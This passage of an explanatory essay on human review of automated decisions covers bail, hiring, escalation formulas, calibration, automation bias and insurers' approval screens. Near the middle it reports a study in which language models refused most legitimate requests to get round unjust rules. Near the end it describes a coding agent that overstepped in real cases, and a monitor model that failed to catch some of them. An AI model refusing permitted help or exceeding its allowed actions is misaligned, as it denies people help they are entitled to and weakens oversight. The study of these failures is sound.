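| 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 | +18 |
| 30 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 60 | 78 | 30 | 48 | −18 |

Overriding the model increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of her overrides are right, which is hard to achieve when the model is right 80% of the time. In the last row, she catches nearly every broken leg, but the insurer still ends up with more mistakes than if it had used the model alone.

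The result changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If refusing a scan that a patient needed is three times as bad as paying for a useless one, an override is worth making whenever its chance of being right is above one in four. The 30 correct overrides in the last row then add 90 points and the 48 wrong ones subtract 48, so the physician has done more good than harm. Somebody has to decide on the three-to-one ratio, because the model can't provide it.

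### Bail judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions are a good test of overrides because the judge's task is mainly prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges had to release most defendants before trial and consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again. A points-based algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

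A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at spotting risk. To avoid confusing leniency with skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if all the defendants below that score had been released.

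The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

These better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they used the other information in the file differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that a pretrial officer had noted, such as a threat to a victim. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors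 such as race, while the better judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant had any money.

The court would have trouble letting only the best tenth of judges override the algorithm, because those judges are hard to identify. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates are mostly too imprecise to single out individuals. The better judges had similar politics and experience to the rest, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

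The judges also had little chance to find a broken leg. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and lasted under five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant a question. More contact might not have helped, since in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

Other bail studies differ on how much algorithms improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which replacing judges with a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Those judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. But the first randomised field trial of a risk score, with 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in errors between decisions made with the score and without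 it. A further analysis of that trial found that the score's own recommendations were wrong more often than the unaided decisions, because it recommended cash bail too readily. An algorithm should therefore be followed only if it has been compared with the people it would replace.

### Hiring and sentencing

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar pattern in hiring at 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. New employees stayed about 15% longer once a firm had the test, but managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If those managers had been using good private information, their exceptions should have turned out better than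 the test predicted.

A manager might reply that she wasn't trying to hire the person who would stay longest. That is a weak excuse if the firm's main problem is turnover, but a judge passing sentence has a much stronger case for pursuing aims other than the one a score predicts. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined sentencing after judges began to receive risk scores. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, partly because judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested they had other aims. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the defendant's age, marital status and job all predicted more lenient departures.

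A judge who gives a 19-year-old a light sentence may know that young people reoffend more often, but think that they also deserve less blame. The sentence looks like a mistake if it is judged only by reoffending, but the law allows a judge to consider blame. The same study found that Black defendants received longer sentences than the algorithm recommended, which no legitimate aim explains. A reviewer can therefore depart from a formula because of a proper value or a prejudice, and we can't distinguish the two from accuracy statistics alone.

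### People and models together

Most organisations that use a model give its advice to a person and hope that the pair will do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) tested this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the model.

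Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which performed better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are better at a task than the software are probably also better at noticing its mistakes. Combining the two tended to worsen results on decisions between fixed options and improve them on tasks such as writing. A reviewer's choice to approve or refuse is a decision between fixed options.

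Research since then hasn't overturned this result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) still describes human-AI teams that beat both of their members as elusive. Its experiment found a different benefit. When 48 people without legal training made parole decisions with the AI's advice and a chart of how biased the AI might be, they showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone. In the Los Angeles default judgment experiment, assisted students did slightly better than the assistant alone, but the difference could have been chance.

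Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who had only just started using the software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. A reviewer might learn where the model is weak, or might stop checking its output. If a tool helps on the first day and does harm by the hundredth, a trial that averages the two periods could find no effect. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose starting and stopping the tool at different times for different people, which would also show whether reviewers get worse at working without it.

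### When no later outcome settles the question

All of these comparisons need a known outcome to check predictions against, such as whether a released defendant appeared in court or an employee stayed in the job. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout summarize the research as showing that formulas are at least as reliable as experts given the same evidence, but they limit this claim to "problems of social prediction". One of their examples is a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux wine and predicts those prices better than expert tasters do. Auction results can be used to check predictions of the price, but not judgments of whether the wine is good.

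Many of the conditions in earlier sections resemble the second question. No later event will reveal whether a conflict of interest was material, or whether a truck on a pedestal counted as a "vehicle" under the park rule. If one judge awards $40,000 for a ruined hand and another awards $70,000, nothing that later happens to the claimant will show which award was correct. Researchers can count how often a formula agrees with a panel of experts, but the formula can at best match the panel, because the panel's answers are the standard for judging it.

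The research on prediction doesn't carry over directly because there is no independent standard of accuracy for these questions. Predicting arrests better than judges do doesn't establish how much risk justifies keeping somebody in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that whether to treat a 20% or a 45% risk as high is a normative choice, which the algorithm's designers have to make before the algorithm can recommend anything.

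Reviewers still need to be consistent when they make value judgements, since two claimants with the same hand injury shouldn't get different awards because one of them had a hearing after lunch. Many judgement conditions also depend partly on a prediction. Whether the warehouse worker's scan is medically necessary depends partly on how likely it is to find something that needs treatment, and a good model may well estimate that better than a physician. If the model's estimate is 6%, the physician should have a specific reason before she replaces it with her own hunch of 20%. Whether a 6% chance justifies the scan is a separate question, and the studies of bail and hiring give no reason to think that using a formula would produce a better answer.

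### Could a language model supply the judgement?

Unlike the formulas in the older studies, a current language model can read the whole file and the policy and write down reasons, so it might do both the interpreting and the predicting. In the choice-of-law experiment described earlier, GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than federal judges did.

Similar evidence comes from medicine, where Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage the patients in five written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and the model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model would probably score higher. Experts wrote the scoring guide, so the scores measure agreement with expert opinion rather than patient outcomes. The results are still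 relevant to insurers' physicians, who also work from written files and never examine the patient. If a model reads such files as well as these physicians do, insurers need a reason other than skill at reading files to keep them.

A reviewer also has to recognise when a rule should give way. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond to people who have a good reason to break a rule. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting round rules imposed by governments, landlords, employers and others. Some of the rules came from a body with no authority to make them, some were unjust or absurd, and some had been applied unfairly. Others were sound, but the person had a compelling reason for an exception. The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem at once. A control group of requests concerned fair rules that deserved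 to be followed.

Across 18 configurations, the models failed to help with 75.4% of requests where the rule should not have applied. These failures include replies that offered sympathy or suggested a complaint without giving the requested help. Among requests that did not call for information that could be dangerous in itself, the models still declined 59.6%. They helped least often (22.7% of the time) when the rule was sound but the person deserved an exception, which is the situation reviewers face most often.

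In 56.5% of their refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed but still declined to help. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that classified the replies found such discussion more often than human checkers did. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the deserving requests, the most of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules, so being more helpful was not enough to solve the problem. The Gemini and Claude models were best at distinguishing the two kinds of request, though none did it well.

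The study is only indirect evidence about models as reviewers. A chatbot that has only a stranger's side of a story has some reason to be cautious, and it has no authority to waive a landlord's rule. A model that an insurer instructed to consider exceptions and gave the patient's file might behave quite differently, and the experiment gave the models no such instructions. The study does suggest that an insurer should first test whether a patient's special circumstances can change the model's decision, because mentioning them in its reasons doesn't show that they can. The insurer could run pairs of files that are identical except for a fact that ought to matter, and check whether the decision changes.

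Even a model that passed would repeat its remaining errors in every similar file, and using another copy of it to review appeals wouldn't help much. If ten physicians share 20,000 requests, each misses different things, so an appeal may reach someone who sees what the first physician missed.

### Judging well and answering for the decision

People who defend human review often conflate two claims. One is that people judge better than software, which is false for many predictions and hard to test for questions of value. The other is that somebody must be accountable for the decision, which could be true even if the software judged better.

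Suppose a model decides 92 in every 100 requests correctly and the insurer's physicians decide 88 correctly. Giving the physicians the final word would lead to four more mistakes per hundred requests, but a person with the power to decide differently would handle each request and could be required to explain her decision. That may justify the extra mistakes when deciding what the insurer owes a patient in pain, but not when checking whether a form is a duplicate. Appeals might correct some of the mistakes, but too few patients appeal for an insurer to rely on this.

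Making people answerable doesn't automatically make them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that, in borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

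An organisation can hold a person responsible for decisions without inviting her to second-guess every prediction. The insurer could let the physician depart from the model's 6% estimate only if she names a fact that the model didn't use. She could cite "fever since the injection on 14 March", which a colleague could check, but not "clinical impression". She could still decide for herself whether 6% is enough for this patient, because that isn't something the model predicts.

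## Deciding which cases reach a person

The physician has to see a file before she can name a fact that the model didn't use. The insurer has to choose which files to send her before anyone has read them. If it sends too few, mistakes go through unseen, and if it sends too many, she has little time for each.

### Five triggers and their gaps

An automated system can escalate a case for several reasons. The table applies five common ones to the insurer.

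| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement condition in the rule | The policy requires medical necessity | Judgement conditions that someone has marked as checkable |
| Missing or contradictory facts | One page puts the numbness in the left foot and another in the right | A complete, consistent record that is false |
| Low model confidence | A model gives a 55% chance that a physician would approve | Confident mistakes |
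| An adverse or irreversible outcome | The system would otherwise refuse the scan | Wrongful approvals |
| A request from the person affected | The patient asks for a physician to look at her file | People who don't know that they can ask |

The first trigger works only if somebody has sorted the conditions correctly. Rhodes points out that every plan to escalate hard cases assumes this.

The last trigger depends on what people know about the process. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that visa applicants rarely learn how their files moved through the system, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting was used.

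One trigger can catch some of the errors that another misses. If a model is confident but wrong and would refuse a scan, the refusal still sends the file to a physician. But if a policy has only checkable conditions and a clinic's tidy but false record leads to an approval, none of the five triggers applies, and the patient has no reason to complain.

### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow studied a similar choice in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. A machine could reject a letter it couldn't read instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule that Chow published in 1970. Under this rule, if a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

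Chow's rule gives each rejection a fixed cost. A human reviewer can also be wrong, so a rule for escalation needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the automatic result is wrong.
- r is the chance that the result is wrong after review.
- E is the cost of an error.
- C is the cost of a review.

If the insurer lets the automatic result stand, its expected cost is pE. If it pays for a review, its expected cost is C + rE. It should therefore escalate when pE is greater than C + rE, which rearranges to:

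(p − r)E > C

If the reviewer is perfect, r is zero and the rule becomes p > C/E, which is Chow's rule. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models, assuming that the person's answer is correct.

Suppose a review costs the insurer $60 and a physician who reads the file properly is wrong 5% of the time.

| p | r | E | Expected saving, (p − r)E | Escalate? |
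|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $500 | $25 | No |
| 30% | 5% | $500 | $125 | Yes |
| 10% | 5% | $5,000 | $250 | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | $500 | $50 | No |
| 30% | 30% | $500 | $0 | No |

When an error costs $500, the break-even point is a 17% chance that the automatic result is wrong, but this falls to 6.2% when an error costs $5,000. A wrongful refusal may cost much more than a wrongful approval, so the insurer may need a separate threshold for each.

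The last two rows show what happens when the reviewer copies the system. If she accepts the system's answer without reading the file in six cases out of ten and reads properly in the other four, her error rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%, and the review costs more than it saves. If she always copies the system, r equals p and the insurer gains nothing for its $60. The insurer therefore has to measure r on the cases it escalates, showing the reviewer the system's recommendation if she normally sees it.

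The formula applies only where the organisation has a choice. If the law or the policy requires a physician to decide medical necessity, a low p doesn't remove that duty. For many judgement conditions, p and r measure only disagreement with the organisation's chosen experts.

### When the confidence score is wrong

An organisation that takes p from a model's stated confidence can get the threshold badly wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports how confident models from six laboratories said they were in their answers to a set of questions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

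If a model were as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol about back scans, the insurer would set p at 2% when the true figure was 18%. With r at 5%, a review would appear to do more harm than good. In fact, it would save an expected $65 if an error costs $500, just above the review's $60 cost, and $650 if an error costs $5,000. The insurer can correct for this by grouping past cases by the model's stated confidence and using each group's observed error rate as p.

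On some tasks, a model's stated confidence can be a misleading guide to which answers need human review. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify which answer a teenager had written. Three of them, including GPT-4o, tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so sending only their low-confidence answers to people would have picked the wrong cases. Switching to a newer or more accurate model doesn't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

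Letting the model decide when to escalate adds another problem, because models differ in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films, along with an estimate of how likely a prediction was to be correct. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when that estimate was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time when it was 91%. A company that swapped one for the other would greatly change its reviewers' workload even if its policy stayed the same. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and letting it reason more, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A simpler solution is to keep the threshold in ordinary code and use the model only to help estimate p.

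An AI's confidence can still be a good trigger for human review when researchers have tested it on the task. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes a study of more than 41,000 Dutch screening mammograms. In a simulation, AI decided the result when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read each of the remaining scans. The radiologists' workload fell by 38%, and cancer detection was comparable to standard practice.

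Catching more errors can also mean automating less. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested software that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 1,000 past cases. Recalibrating the software and setting stricter thresholds raised the share of its wrong predictions that went to a person from 72.1% to 96.3%. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also reports that the tuned software was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided without review, and that errors in those cases made up 0.5% of all cases. These figures imply that it decided about one case in six without review, down from more than one in four before tuning.

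### Learning to defer

Sending a case to a person whenever a model's confidence falls below a threshold does not account for whether that person would do better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reading one X-ray correctly and the radiologist has a 60% chance. On a second X-ray, the model has a 90% chance and the radiologist 98%. With a threshold of 80%, the radiologist would receive only the first X-ray, which the model is more likely to read correctly. *Learning to defer* trains software to choose cases by the reviewer's expected advantage over the model, so it would send the radiologist the second X-ray instead.

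The software learns from past cases, their correct answers and the reviewer's answers. It learns both to answer cases itself and to predict when the reviewer is more likely to be right than it is. The basic method includes no fee for review. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds one, so asking an expert is worthwhile only when it is expected to reduce losses by more than the fee, much as in the formula above.

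A reviewer's advantage can change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They built a version of learning to defer that accounts for such changes and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. They scored each system by how often it would rank a random X-ray with a given finding above one without it. The standard method scored 0.792 and theirs scored 0.837.

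The researchers exaggerated the simulated tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same gain. They also replayed real answers from three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with the standard method, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

For a judgement condition such as medical necessity, software that assigns cases to reviewers can learn only which physicians agree with a panel of experts. It also has a reviewer's results only for the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them because she seems tired, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her a few extra cases to check.

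Sometimes the system needs a fact from the expert more than a decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a setting in which a model has a patient's vital signs and a doctor can obtain the patient's spoken history. The paper shows that in some situations neither one alone does better than chance, so no way of dividing the cases between them helps. A model that receives both the vital signs and the history does better. The insurer could ask the clinic whether the numbness is now constant before it takes up a physician's time.

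### How many cases reviewers can handle

Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 6% of them. At ten minutes each, those 600 cases take 100 hours to review. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day reading files, the organisation needs about 17 reviewers. The table shows how the time per case changes if the number of reviewers stays the same.

| Share escalated | Cases a day | Minutes per case |
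|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 20 |
| 6% | 600 | 10 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 5 |
| 24% | 2,400 | 2.5 |

If the share of cases sent to reviewers doubles to 12% and they still spend ten minutes on each, 600 cases go unread each day, and after 20 working days 12,000 people are waiting.

Doubling the share of cases sent to reviewers can reduce the number of errors they prevent. Suppose the system is wrong in 30% of the 600 most doubtful cases each day and 15% of the next 600. Reviewers are wrong 5% of the time with ten minutes per case and 12% with five. Reviewing only the first 600 prevents 150 errors a day (600 × 25%). Reviewing all 1,200 leaves five minutes per case and prevents 108 errors in the first group and 18 in the second, or 126 in total. A manager who lowers the threshold for review to be cautious would therefore have 24 more errors a day.

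Reviewer fatigue could make the loss larger. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that reviewers improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire. Past that point, each extra case makes mistakes more likely on later ones. An organisation with a fixed staff should therefore rank cases by (p − r)E and escalate only as many as its reviewers can read properly. If the law requires it to review more than that, it has to hire more reviewers or accept a delay.

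### Reviewing refusals, approvals or both

Many organisations automate only favourable decisions, as insurers do when software can approve a scan but only a physician can refuse one. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada does the same. Its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) states that the department's tools can approve straightforward applications but cannot refuse them or recommend refusal. For example, when visitors apply to stay longer, a tool approves eligibility in routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of those too. An officer still runs the security checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval.

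Officers could come to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign, so the department trains them not to. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media, argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. She cites internal figures suggesting that they spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. The department says officers don't directly see the output of its tool for finding risk patterns.

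The US Social Security Administration concentrates its reviews on approvals instead. State agencies decide disability claims, and federal law requires the administration to review at least half of the approvals before they take effect. The administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) describes its targeted reviews of denials as discretionary. According to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, the administration reviewed 354,496 approvals in the 2024 fiscal year and expected about 5,700 to become denials. It estimated the programme would save $919 million in lifetime benefits and cost $74 million, including appeals.

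A programme that reviews only approvals can't reveal wrongful denials. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Services Disability Decisions* (2008) compares such a programme with a smaller one that checked both approvals and denials in 2006.

| Programme | Approvals reviewed | Changed to denials | Denials reviewed | Changed to approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals only | 265,185 | 5,267 (2.0%) | 0 | 0 |
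| Both directions | 17,492 | 281 (1.6%) | 20,698 | 946 (4.6%) |

In the two-way programme, reviewers' checks led to a changed decision almost three times as often for denials as for approvals. Some examiners said they did more work to document approvals because reviewers were more likely to check them. The inspector general found no culture of denying claims, but the extra paperwork for approvals gives busy examiners a reason to prefer denials.

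One reasonable argument for checking approvals more often than denials is that a claimant can appeal a wrongful denial, while a wrongful approval may cost money for decades without anybody complaining. The argument is weaker where few people appeal, as with health insurance, so the insurer should still send every proposed denial to a physician. A lender needs to check both approvals and denials, since a loan the borrower can't repay harms the borrower too.

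### Why automatic passes need a random sample

If the insurer reviews only refusals and other escalated cases, it won't know how often its system approves requests wrongly. Checking a random sample of approvals can provide an estimate, and may also reveal a judgement condition that someone sorted wrongly. The sample has to be random because cases chosen for their likelihood of error don't show the overall error rate. For example, the Social Security Administration uses a statistical model to pick denials that are especially likely to be wrong, which is a good way to find errors but can't establish how common they are among all denials.

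Canada's employment insurance programme makes random manual checks for a similar kind of case. When new information arrives about an old claim, a model predicts whether it would change the benefit, so that the department can close claims where it wouldn't. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports that the model identifies these claims with 90% accuracy, and that in the worst case a person misses out on a higher benefit. An officer will redo the calculation on request, but people who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask.

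Reviewers need time set aside for checking the sample. If the organisation with 10,000 cases passes the 9,400 it doesn't escalate, a 1% sample of those is 94 files. Checking them would take about 16 of its 100 reviewer-hours. The right sample size depends on how rare the errors are.

### When a check can't run

Suppose the public register of clinicians' licences goes offline for a morning. If the insurer's program treats the missing answer as a pass, it may approve a scan that an unlicensed person ordered. If it treats the missing answer as a fail, it refuses hundreds of valid requests. The program should hold the requests and run the check again when the register is back.

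Engineers say that a system that stops in this way "fails closed". Rhodes built COVER on the same principle. If a record lacks a field that a check needs, or the check crashes, COVER sends the condition to a model judge instead of trusting the check. Nguy applies the principle to software that searches for the policies relevant to an action. If the search finds none, the organisation must have chosen a fallback in advance, and the software must not treat the empty result as permission.

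Not every held case needs a reviewer. If the outage affected all 10,000 of a day's cases, sending them to people would create about 1,667 hours of work, and the reviewers couldn't look up the licences either. But a hold needs a time limit, because a patient whose request waits three weeks goes without her scan just as if the insurer had refused it. For an urgent request, staff could phone the licensing board, or approve the scan and check the licence later.

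## The approval step

Even when a file reaches the right physician, she may not read it. Her screen may show the software's recommendation beside a button for accepting it, and she has probably accepted the last thirty. Whether she notices that the next one is wrong depends partly on her skill, but also on what the screen shows first and how much work it takes to disagree.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

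*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

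| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists follow a real product's mistakes. Still, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell by 37 percentage points on a task close to their daily work.

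Part of the explanation is probably *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards an answer they have already seen. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that AI suggestions anchor people more strongly when they have less time to decide.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Half the physicians received sound suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with the sound suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, which had errors in three of the six cases. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't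 show how the physicians would have done without any advice.

Other studies found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that it was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes and found none. These findings may not apply to an insurer's physicians, who are also experts but don't meet the patient and may never learn that they made a mistake.

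Beck and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written them and put in the errors. They randomly varied three features of the task and measured performance on the last seven figures:

- Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, and accepted more of the errors.
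- Half could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference.
- For half, the first three figures were all correct, and for the others they were all wrong. This made no meaningful difference either.

Overall, people scored 68% with the extra typing and 66% without it, because they also rejected fewer correct figures when they did the typing. But an insurer that cares more about wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals can't treat the two effects as cancelling out.

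The kind of error mattered far more than any of the three features. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. A physician checking for a mistake about medical necessity is usually looking for this third kind of error.

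### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

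Experts do this as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. They knew that the second reading was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, though people would presumably try harder with real patients.

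*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss rare targets. It found strong support for the explanation that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, and none for the explanation that they become worse at seeing one. The shift toward demanding more evidence was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

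If reviewers reading patients' files behave like people searching pictures, which is a different task, they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the software improves. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong in 20 of every 100 files and the physician misses 10% of those errors. She catches 18 and misses two. After an upgrade, the software is wrong in two of every 100 files, and she now misses 30% of the errors. Patients are better off, because on average only 0.6 errors per 100 files get through, but she catches only 1.4 errors for the same hours of work.

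Researchers have had limited success in countering the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found a simpler partial remedy. People who were used to answering "nothing there" sometimes gave that answer before they could stop themselves, and letting them correct their previous answer recovered many of the misses. In later experiments, people still missed some kinds of rare target. An approval screen could hold every decision for a minute so that reviewers can correct it before it is sent.

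### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Programmers who use AI agents get frequent approval requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

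To find out whether people were reading the approval prompts, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions instead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

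Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer guarding a company's live database might do much better. In a separate test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who carefully check every action.

When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Many rejections may have been about taste rather than safety, but users were evidently reading the plans. Where possible, an organisation should probably replace 50 small approvals with one question about the plan and let fixed checks enforce the details.

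### Evidence before the recommendation

For the back scan, the insurer could arrange the approval step in this order:

1. The physician sees the clinic's notes and the exact question that the fixed checks left open.
2. She records a provisional view.
3. The software shows its recommendation, with links to the pages it relies on.
4. She decides and gives her reasons.

The reviewer should be asked "Is an MRI scan of the lower back medically necessary for this patient now?" rather than "Approve this request?" The second question could lead her to recheck the deadline and the procedure code, which software has already verified. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which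 they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted a clearer idea of what their job was.

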